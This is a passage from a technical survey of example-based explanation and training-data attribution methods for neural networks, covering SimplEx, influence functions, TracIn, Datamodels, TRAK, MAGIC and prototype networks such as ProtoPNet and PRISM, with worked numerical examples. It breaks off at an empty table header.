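**The integrated Jacobian.** The weights do not show which features of a corpus example matter, so SimplEx adds another calculation. It starts from a baseline input, such as a black image or a patient with average values, and moves in a straight line to the corpus example in 200 small steps. At each step it measures how fast the representation changes with each feature. For feature i, with value x_i in the corpus example and b_i in the baseline, the integrated Jacobian is

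j_i = (x_i − b_i) × (average rate of change of the representation with feature i along the line)

The vectors j_i add up to the shift from the baseline's representation to the corpus example's. SimplEx scores each feature by how far its j_i extends along the direction from the baseline's representation to the query's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A positive score means the feature moves the representation towards the query's. If the mixture is exact, multiplying each score by its corpus example's weight and summing over all features and examples gives 1.

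To test these scores, Crabbé and colleagues blackened the highest-scoring pixels in a corpus of 500 digits and fitted the mixtures again. When they changed only a few pixels, the residual rose more with these scores than with integrated gradients, a similar method that tracks the output instead of the representation. With more pixels, the difference disappeared. The scores also depend on the baseline. If a feature has the same value in the corpus example and the baseline, x_i − b_i is zero and the feature gets no credit. With a black baseline, the black gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 therefore get no credit.

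### How close the mixtures come

Crabbé and colleagues tested how accurately SimplEx reconstructs representations and logits on two datasets. The first contained records of 240,486 American patients with prostate cancer, and the task was to predict whether each patient would die of it. Since 93.8% had not, they trained and tested the network on a balanced subset of 42,000 patients, and used a corpus of 100 patients for SimplEx. The second dataset was MNIST, with a corpus of 1,000 digits.

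They measured precision by R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always using the average. SimplEx scored close to 1 on both datasets, for both representations and logits, and its precision levelled off at about five corpus examples. The nearest-neighbour baselines averaged the closest corpus examples, either equally or with more weight on nearer ones. Their precision rose with the first few neighbours, then fell as less relevant ones were added.

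SimplEx beats these baselines in representation space partly because of how it is defined. It searches the convex hull for the point with the smallest error, and every average of neighbours is in that hull, so with no limit on the number of examples, an average can at best equal SimplEx. It is more informative that five examples were enough. Both networks had 50 entries in their last hidden layer, and an exact mixture in 50 dimensions can need as many as 51 examples. A close fit with five suggests that the representations varied mainly in a few directions.

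The representer formula did very badly as a baseline, with an average R² for the logits of −7.2 on MNIST and about −66 million on the cancer data. But Crabbé and colleagues did not apply the formula as Yeh and colleagues intended. They summed over the corpus instead of the whole training set, and they acknowledge that their networks had probably not reached a stationary point. The formula also divides by λ, which was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.00001 for the cancer network. This magnified any imbalance in the sum 10,000 times more for the cancer network than for MNIST, which probably explains most of the gap between the two scores.

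Influence scores did not work as mixture weights either. When Crabbé and colleagues weighted the most helpful MNIST examples in proportion to their influence, the mixtures reconstructed the query's representation poorly. An example can help a network learn to classify the query without being useful for reconstructing the query's representation.

A corpus example that the network never trained on cannot have caused the prediction, however large its weight, and the network does not compute its logits from the corpus. SimplEx therefore supports the claim that the mixture as a whole resembles the query, but the individual examples may not. For instance, five patients can together match a query that none of them closely resembles.

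### Two exact mixtures of the same query

The same query can have several equally good sets of weights, so the weights don't necessarily measure each example's importance. Suppose representations have two entries, x and y, the query is at (0.5, 0.5), and the corpus consists of four sparrows at the corners of a square. The model predicts a clay-coloured sparrow if the logit 3x − 2y + 0.5 is positive and a Brewer's sparrow if it is negative. The query's logit is 1.0.

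| Corpus example | Representation | Logit | Weight in one mixture | Weight in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | (1, 0) | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both mixtures give exactly (0.5, 0.5) and a logit of 1.0, but they share no examples. A birdwatcher shown A and B would see two birds that the network classifies as clay-coloured sparrows, and might find the prediction reassuring. A birdwatcher shown C and D would see one bird that the network strongly classifies as a clay-coloured sparrow and another that it classifies as a Brewer's sparrow, and might think the prediction was a close call.

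Any blend of the two mixtures is also exact, so A's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.5. SimplEx starts its search from equal weights, which are already exact here, so it would stop at 0.25 for each bird. If the user asked for only two examples, both pairs would have the same residual, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.

Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures need not be unique. They prove that a mixture is unique if the corpus representations are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others with weights, possibly negative, that add up to 1. Such a corpus can have at most one more example than the representation has entries. The limit was 51 for both of their networks, and their corpora had 100 and 1,000 examples. When a corpus exceeds the limit, every query in the interior of the hull has infinitely many exact mixtures. Near-duplicates cause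 the same problem. If a corpus contains twelve almost identical photographs, a mixture can give one of them a weight of 0.6 or each of them a weight of 0.05.

In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) built on SimplEx by choosing, among the small sets of examples whose hull contains the query, the set whose hull has the least volume. They state that this makes the mixture unique under mild conditions. In the square, however, the pairs A–B and C–D tie because both span lines with zero area. Moving the query to (0.6, 0.5) still leaves a tie, this time between two triangles of equal area. Triangle ABC gives B a weight of 0.5 and C 0.1, while triangle BCD gives B 0.1 and C 0.5. A less regular corpus would usually have a single smallest hull, but the rejected mixtures would be just as accurate.

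The range of weights each example can have across all the equally good mixtures would be a better guide to its importance. For the query at (0.6, 0.5), B and C can each have a weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and A and D from 0 to 0.4. Every exact mixture therefore includes B and C, but A or D can be left out. A single set of weights would not show this difference.

Sun and colleagues also changed the mixture's purpose, using it to choose actions such as medical treatments. Their system represents each candidate action as a mixture of past decisions and estimates its value by applying the same weights to the values of those decisions. It then picks the candidate with the highest estimated value among those whose residual is small enough. Because the examples enter the computation here, a different choice among equally good mixtures could change the action as well as the explanation.

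### What else changes the mixture

The explanation also depends on the corpus, so two doctors with different corpora can get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The scale of the representation matters too. The kind of rescaling that makes cosines arbitrary leaves every exact mixture exact, but for a query outside the hull, it can change the nearest point in the hull and therefore the weights.

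The choice of layer can affect whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes but the prediction does not. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, studied networks whose output stays the same under certain changes to the input, such as shifting a heartbeat recording in time. A faithful explanation should cite the same examples before and after the shift. Methods that score examples by the loss always did, but methods that use representations, as SimplEx does, were guaranteed to do so only at layers whose representations also stayed the same. Averaging the explanation over all the shifts removes the problem but takes more computation.

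The examples also depend heavily on what the network learned to do. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) extended SimplEx and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to networks trained without labels. They trained networks on MNIST to reproduce digits, remove noise, fill in missing parts or classify the digits, then used the nearest-neighbour method to score 1,000 training examples for each query. Scores from networks trained for different tasks had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.12. The digits that best explain a representation in one network may therefore be poor choices for another, even when both learned from the same images.

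## Which training examples caused the prediction?

Testing whether a training example caused a prediction requires a second model, trained on different data, whereas neighbours and mixtures describe a single trained model. The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which trains one model on all n examples and another without example z, then compares their losses on the query. If the loss is higher without z, z was helping. Doing this for every training photograph in Caltech-UCSD Birds would take 5,994 extra training runs, so researchers usually estimate the difference instead. Koh and Liang did so with influence functions, which statisticians had developed in the 1970s for much smaller models.

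### The influence function

The method works out how the trained parameters would respond to a tiny change in an example's weight, then extrapolates to removing the example altogether. Let R be the average training loss, and suppose training has found its minimum, where the gradient of R is zero. Giving z a little extra weight ε moves the minimum to a new point, where

(gradient of R) + ε × (gradient of the loss on z) = 0

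Close to the old minimum, the gradient of R is roughly HΔ. Here Δ is the shift in the parameters and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which describes how the loss curves. If g′ is the gradient of the loss on z, the condition becomes HΔ + εg′ = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹g′. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Taking the dot product of the shift with the query's gradient g gives

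change in the query's loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) g · H⁻¹g′

Each factor has its own role:

- The training gradient g′ shows how z pulls on the parameters. The pull is close to zero if the model already fits z almost perfectly, and strong if z is an outlier or has the wrong label.
- The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ shows how far the parameters give way. In directions where the training loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place. In flat directions, one example can move them a long way.
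- The query gradient g shows which parameter changes matter for this query.

Koh and Liang left factors out of the influence calculation for a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the part of g′ that reflects the training loss, many images wrongly appeared influential. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 appeared to help the model recognise other 7s, even those that were harmful.

For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹g without building H, by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H, which takes much less computation. They do this once per query, then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

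### A fit with three points

Suppose the model is y = θx, fitted by least squares to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). Then θ = (1 + 4 + 0)/(1 + 4 + 9) = 5/14, and the prediction at x = 2 is about 0.71. Without (3, 0), θ is 5/5 = 1 and the prediction is 2.

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient at the point (3, 0) is 3 × 15/14 = 45/14, because the fitted line passes 15/14 above that point. The second derivatives of the three losses add up to 14. The formula therefore gives an estimated shift in θ of (45/14)/14, or about 0.23, which raises the prediction only to about 1.17.

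The estimate is too small because the formula keeps H fixed, so it still includes the removed point's curvature. The point's share of the total curvature is called its leverage. For (3, 0), the leverage is 9/14, or 0.64. The remaining points have a curvature of only 5, so the true shift is (45/14)/5, or 0.64. In least squares, dividing the estimated shift by 1 minus the leverage always gives the exact shift.

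| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated prediction at x = 2 | Prediction after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| (3, 0) | 0.64 | 1.17 | 2.00 |

The estimates rank the points correctly but understate the larger effects. When there are thousands of examples, most have very little leverage, though an unusual example can still have a lot.

### Supporting and opposing examples

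If the true value at x = 2 is 2, the first two points support the right answer and (3, 0) opposes it. The estimated changes in the prediction are −0.09, −0.37 and +0.46, which add up to zero. The changes add up to zero for any model at a minimum of its training loss, because the gradients of the training examples sum to zero there. By this measure, every prediction of such a model has as much opposition as support, so showing only the supporting examples leaves out half of the explanation.

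Whether an example counts as supporting also depends on the label used for the query. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the predicted label, so a positive score means removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) defines support relative to the correct label. When a two-class model makes a mistake, an example that supports the predicted label opposes the correct one. The predicted label is the right choice for explaining why the model gave its answer.

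Koh and Liang used the correct label to trace an error they had deliberately caused. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital, after removing all but four of the children under ten. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had been readmitted made the prediction worse, while the fourth improved it. The model's coefficients gave a weaker clue, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

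A single score for a training photograph does not show which part of it mattered, so Bacha and George measure how the score changes with each pixel. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the method highlighted the person when the query showed a person and the dog when the query showed a dog. However, their score is gradient cosine, which does not estimate the effect of removing the photograph from the training set.

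### Adding up the steps of training

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which tracks what happened when training used an example instead of estimating what would have happened without it. In TracIn's ideal form, each training step uses one example, and an example's score is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used it. The scores of all the examples add up to the fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end.

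In a single training pass, the order of the points can determine whether a given point sharply raises the query's loss or has no effect on it. Suppose training on the three points starts at θ = 0 and takes one step per point with a step size of 0.1, and the query is x = 2 with a true value of 2. In the order (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 0), the query's loss falls by 0.38, falls by 1.04 and then rises by 1.24. In the reverse order, (3, 0) has no effect because θ = 0 already fits it perfectly, and the other two points then lower the loss by 1.28 and 0.14.

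Recording every step is impractical, so the usual version relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. At each checkpoint it multiplies the step size by the dot product of the two gradients, then adds up the results:

TracIn score ≈ sum over checkpoints of η(g · g′)

With only the final checkpoint, this method gives the same ranking of examples as the gradient dot product. Earlier checkpoints add information because gradients shrink as the loss levels off.

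TracIn and leave-one-out retraining differ most on duplicates, such as the twelve sparrow photographs from one burst. TracIn gives all twelve high scores, which Garima and colleagues consider an advantage. The scores do identify what the network learned from, but a high score does not mean that the prediction would have changed without that photograph.

"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tests TracIn mainly on finding wrong labels. With 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 changed, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabeled images in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points placed fewer than half there. This is useful for cleaning data, but it does not show that TracIn can predict the result of retraining.

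### Learning from many retrained models

*Datamodels* takes the opposite approach and does the retraining. It trains many networks on random subsets of the data and records each one's margin on the query, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training examples included

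A penalty pushes the weights of most examples to zero. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set and used the same networks for every query. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor. For new random halves, the formula's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual results.

This is strong evidence that a simple sum can describe how a network's output depends on its training data, at least for subsets like those used in the fit. But a weight measures an example's average effect when half the data is missing. If the example is a photograph from the burst of twelve, about half of its near-duplicates are missing too, so the photograph may matter more than it does in the full training set. Fitting the weights also takes too much compute for large models, since *DsDm* (2024) reports that such a regression needs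 at least thousands of trained models.

*TRAK* (2023) aims for similar results with far fewer models. It treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values, which lets it represent each input by a gradient. Random projection compresses these gradients into short vectors while roughly preserving their dot products. The problem then resembles logistic regression, for which influence estimates work well. TRAK averages the resulting scores over several trained networks. Its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits the network.

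### Are influence functions accurate in deep networks?

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and H may not have an inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to each diagonal entry of H.

Koh and Liang's first checks were encouraging. For logistic regression on MNIST, the estimates closely matched retraining. For a small network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the two was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. They also used the method to change the dog and fish classifier's predictions. Imperceptibly altering one of its 1,800 training images and retraining flipped the prediction for 335 of 591 test images. But they trained only the network's top layer, so this was again close to logistic regression.

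Basu, Pope and Feizi tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). For each network, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a query and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. For the MNIST query with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the small network but 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's correlation was 0.36 for the query with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a median loss. In a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. On ImageNet, correlations were below 0.15 for both queries tested.

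The retraining is part of the problem. To save time, Basu and colleagues started from the trained network and trained it further without the chosen image. On ImageNet, two more passes through the data with nothing removed changed the loss on one query by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

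- The formula describes a small change to the finished network, whereas full retraining starts from random parameters and may end up at a different minimum.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
- Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so further training changes predictions even when no example has been removed.
- The formula is a straight-line approximation.
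- The calculation of H⁻¹g is inexact.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. The last two, which are errors in the ordinary sense, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. In the three-point fit, by contrast, the whole error came from the straight-line approximation.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that influence functions do estimate, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished network and looks for the parameters that minimise

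(change in predictions on the training set) − ε × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the original parameters)

where λ is the damping. In effect, the network becomes worse at z while keeping its other predictions and parameters close to what they were. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples from MNIST, one at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three measures of the change in test loss.

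| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Retraining from the finished network | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The first column is a harsh test because most random examples have very little effect, and a ranking of 20 tiny effects is mostly noise. Basu and colleagues ranked only the most influential images, which helps explain their higher correlations. The last column is good evidence that the method estimates something definite.

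Bae and colleagues argue that this quantity is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It does not support telling a birdwatcher that the program would have given another answer if it had been trained without a certain photograph, because that is a claim about retraining. An influence score supports a narrower claim about how the prediction would shift if the finished network were adjusted to forget the photograph while otherwise changing as little as possible.

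### Differentiating the training run itself

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the problem by calculating the derivative through the actual training run. The method fixes the starting parameters and the data order, so that the same data always give the same network. It then works backwards from the query's loss through every training step, adding up how much each example's weight contributed. The network doesn't have to be at a minimum of the training loss, and no inverse Hessian is needed.

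They tested it by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, as expected of a linear estimate.

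These results suggest that the earlier methods failed mainly because they approximated the derivative badly, since a linear approximation works well for small removals once the derivative is right. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because TRAK is designed to predict the average over many training runs and the test used one particular run. The test also removed 500 CIFAR-10 images at a time, so it does not directly show how accurate the score of a single image is.

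MAGIC's main drawback is that each query takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, though for a single query this is still less than TRAK or the most common influence approximation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many queries at once. MAGIC also requires a smooth training procedure, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples have regular effects, and many standard procedures have to be adjusted to meet this condition.

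### Influence over many training runs

Fixing the randomness gives a clear answer about one network, but another run on the same data might give a different one. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that an example's true leave-one-out effect varies with the starting parameters and how the examples are batched, and recommends checking this variation before trusting a score.

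Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible outputs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example. One can compare their means, variances or whole shapes.

Suppose four training runs that include a certain photograph give "clay-coloured sparrow" probabilities of 0.70, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.70, and four runs without it give 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50. Both sets average 0.70, so the photograph doesn't change the mean, but it makes the prediction stable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one training point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain.

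Under certain assumptions, the influence function formula is provably the limit of differentiating through a long training run, even if the loss has many minima. This justifies the formula for deep networks better than the original derivation does, but it does not guarantee that the formula is accurate for a particular network whose training stopped early.

Some models also affect their own training data, for example by choosing actions and learning from the results. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing one example can then change which examples come later, so retraining on a fixed list doesn't capture the full effect of the change.

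### Approximations for language models

The problem of long gradients is worse in language models, because a text's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, as *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) notes. Many researchers therefore scale the gradients to length one. The resulting scores can still rank examples, but they no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

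Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared three methods that work with compressed gradients scaled in this way:

- GradSim is gradient cosine, with no correction for curvature.
- TrackStar estimates curvature from how the entries of the gradients vary together across training texts and queries.
- K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature with two smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two tables of a million entries replace one with a trillion.

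The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the queries that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, so the removed sentences as a group had made the difference. They then ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a query than an incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed group.

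The best result was 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on the reflexives. For facts, the best result was 35% with one collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method and GradSim the weakest.

A sentence from outside the removed group may still have had an effect. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study in which Dai and colleagues tested such indirect evidence by retraining. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

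Other high scores look like side effects of the method. Among the top ten sentences for facts learned from Wikipedia, 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. In a separate count, 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high scores to the scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

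These were small models, each trained once. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Without retraining, we can't tell whether the method missed the documents that mattered or the models had learned those facts from other texts.

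## Are the prototypes a network shows enough to account for its decision?

Influence scores estimate what a different training run would have produced. Explaining a network that calculates its answer from stored prototypes requires no such estimate, because anyone can read its similarity scores and check the arithmetic. But these networks store hundreds or thousands of prototypes and usually display only a few, so the displayed prototypes can be part of the calculation while leaving out others that determined the answer.

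### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

The network that gave a clay-coloured sparrow's head a score of 3.954 is ProtoPNet, designed by Chen and colleagues. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector represents one patch and has 128, 256 or 512 entries.
2. The network calculates the squared distance, d², from each of the 49 vectors to each prototype. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, there are 2,000 prototypes.
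3. It converts each distance to a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
5. It multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds up the products to get a logit for each species.

The similarity score falls steeply with distance. If ε is 0.0001, for example, a patch identical to the prototype scores 9.2, and the scores of 3.954 and 1.447 for the two sparrow heads correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

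Training has three stages. In the first, the weight between a prototype and its own species is fixed at 1, and its weight for every other species at −0.5. Two penalties are added to the usual loss. One pulls at least one patch of each training photograph towards a prototype of the correct species, and the other pushes all the photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species. Each prototype is still only a list of learned numbers, so the second stage replaces it with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, which can be shown as a picture. The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling out other species.

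Replacing the prototypes could change some predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot change a prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the winning logit has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of at least 13.9, so the proof covers only very clear decisions. In practice, ProtoPNet was more accurate than two of six ordinary networks that used the same convolutional layers, and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the other four.

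Because the negative weights end up near zero, a species' logit comes almost entirely from its own ten prototypes. When ProtoPNet classified a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to one woodpecker prototype and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to another. All ten woodpecker prototypes together would nearly account for the woodpecker's logit, but the decision also depends on the other 199 logits being lower.

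### Several patches for one prototype

A single patch also doesn't show which of its properties mattered, as Nauta and colleagues found with the pelican's neck and beak. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) address this with ProtoConcepts, which modifies ProtoPNet and similar networks to display several training patches for each prototype.

In ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in representation space. A patch outside the ball gets a score based on its distance to the centre. Every patch inside gets the same score, the highest the prototype can give, so the explanation can show any training patch inside the ball to represent the prototype. This shared score is a better reason for grouping patches than their looking alike to a person.

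During training, one additional penalty pulls patches of each training photograph towards several prototypes of its class, so that the balls fill up, and another keeps the radii small. Ma and colleagues delete any ball that ends up with no training patch inside, because it has nothing to display. A starting radius that is too small can leave many balls empty. In one network with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 with anything to display, and deleting the others lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a radius of 4.5, 188 remained and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. If the radius is too large, a ball may hold patches with little in common.

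The extra patches can change how a person reads a match. To explain why a photograph showed a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displayed one patch with a red throat, which distinguishes males from females. The ProtoConcepts patches showed red or grey throats, but all included a grey head and the transition to a white breast. The prototype apparently represented more than the red throat, which may not have been its main feature.

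Accuracy was about the same as without the balls (77.9% against 78.0% for one version of ProtoPNet, for example), and people shown the explanations guessed the network's prediction somewhat more often. But the viewer still has to work out what the patches have in common, which may be nothing a person can name. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes this problem in PIP-Net, a related network that shows the ten best-matching patches for each prototype. Some sets of ten clearly mixed several concepts, which a viewer could not have seen from a single patch. The paper proposes splitting such prototypes.

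Showing several patches per prototype does not solve the problem of undisplayed prototypes, either. Ma and colleagues illustrate their method with a Baltimore oriole and display three prototypes, which added 3.91, 3.77 and 3.65 to the oriole's logit. The full logit was 33.24, so these three contributed about a third of it.

### Naming a training example directly

Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025), in *Provenance Networks*, take a more direct approach. They give the network one output for each training image and train it to identify which one it has been given. For a new image, the exemplar is the training image whose output has the highest probability.

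In the simplest version, the predicted class is the exemplar's label, so the exemplar determines the prediction. But a network that learns only to recognise individual images classifies new ones poorly, with 84.6% accuracy on MNIST and 30.3% on CIFAR-10. Kayyam and colleagues raised these figures to 98.8% and 65.1% by replacing the correct answer with a random image of the same class half the time during training. This makes the exemplar partly arbitrary, because training has rewarded the network for choosing any image of the right class.

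Another version has two branches that share their early layers. One predicts the class and the other selects a training image. This version reached 83.2% on CIFAR-10, but the selected image no longer determines the class. The network predicts a class first and then selects an image from that class, so the image matches the prediction even when the prediction is wrong, as usually happens with gradient cosine.

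The second branch recognised 99.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which shows that it had memorised them but doesn't show that an image it names influenced the prediction. The design also needs more weights as the training set grows. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, the output layer of the simplest version needs about 123 million.

### Prototypes in a language model

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, bring prototypes to language models with PRISM, whose largest version has 1.6 billion parameters. Before predicting the next token, PRISM compares its final representation with every prototype by cosine similarity. It keeps the few prototypes with the highest positive cosines, multiplies each by its cosine and adds them up. Whatever this sum fails to reproduce is the residual. Each prototype has a fixed set of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, so

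logits = (residual's logits) + sum of (cosine × prototype's logits)

In one PRISM example, a children's story has Timmy learn that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little". Of the 16 active prototypes, one for common phrases mainly supported "bit" as the next word, one for practical actions supported "help", and a third supported "love", "care" and "creativity". For each prototype, PRISM can also retrieve training texts with similar representations.

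PRISM uses two penalties to keep its prototypes and training tokens close together, whereas ProtoPNet replaces its prototypes with training examples. Ley and colleagues reason that replacement would not suit PRISM because a training text has only one next token at each point, while a prototype should cover the many ways a sentence could continue. In a small model trained on children's stories, the penalties raised the average cosine similarity between a prototype and its nearest token from 0.179 to 0.987, while the prediction loss barely changed, from 1.244 to 1.251. A model can therefore predict well even when its prototypes barely resemble the training data, and the texts retrieved for those prototypes would then explain little.

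The formula for the logits is exact, but this is weak evidence that the prototypes produced them. The residual is defined as whatever the prototypes don't account for, so the sum would be exact for any set of vectors, even random ones. PRISM could calculate the same logits directly from its final representation without using the prototypes, whereas ProtoPNet needs its prototypes because its logits depend on the distances to them.

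Removing one part at a time gives better evidence. In the small model, removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.076, and removing the residual raised it by 0.636. The prediction depended mostly on the prototypes, though removing the residual still increased the loss by half. In a model trained with prototypes from scratch, they provided 94% of the support for the correct token, compared with 60% to 72% when Ley and colleagues added them to a finished model and trained it further.

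PRISM's average accuracy on standard language tests was within 2.5 percentage points of that of ordinary models of the same size. It also scored the influence of training texts 470 times faster than a refined version of K-FAC, because it calculated influence only through the prototypes. The two methods' rankings of the texts overlapped substantially, but both are estimates, and PRISM's ignores any effect a text had on the rest of the network.

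### The same explanation for two different penguins

A short list of prototypes can mislead even when every score in it is correct. Soria, Chihani and colleagues show this in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) with an invented network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image 1 | Score in image 2 |
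|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first image, the emperor's logit is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47, and the royal's is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115. The network predicts a royal penguin. For the second image, the royal's logit is still 115, but the emperor's is 137, so the network predicts an emperor penguin.

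If the explanation shows only the highest-scoring prototype, it shows the royal's beak, with a score of 8, for both images. A viewer would take the beak as the reason for the first prediction, but the beak has the same score when the network predicts the other species.

### What makes an explanation sufficient

An explanation is sufficient if every input that satisfies its facts gets the same prediction. Soria and colleagues call their version an abductive latent explanation because the facts are about the network's internal, or latent, representation of the image.

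A list of the highest-scoring prototypes limits the other scores, because no unlisted prototype can score higher than the lowest score on the list. A worst-case test shows whether the list is sufficient. For each rival class, it sets every unlisted score to zero or to that limit, whichever favours the rival more. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is sufficient.

For the first penguin, listing only the royal's beak is not sufficient, because the other four scores could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the crests score 0 and the other three prototypes score 8, which gives the emperor 216 and the royal 120.

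Adding the next-highest prototype, the emperor's neck patch with a score of 3, makes the explanation sufficient. The remaining scores can be at most 3, so even in the worst case the royal wins by 95 to 81. The added prototype is evidence for the wrong species, but its score limits how much more such evidence there can be.

Listing more evidence for the right species would not have worked. Suppose the explanation gave the scores of the royal's beak and crests, 8 and 2, and showed only that none of the emperor's features scored above 8. In the worst case, the emperor would then score 216 and the royal 150. An explanation made up entirely of supporting prototypes can therefore leave the decision open, however many it includes.

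### How many prototypes it takes

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets and added prototypes in order of score until each list was sufficient. The table gives the average length of these lists.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | All images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
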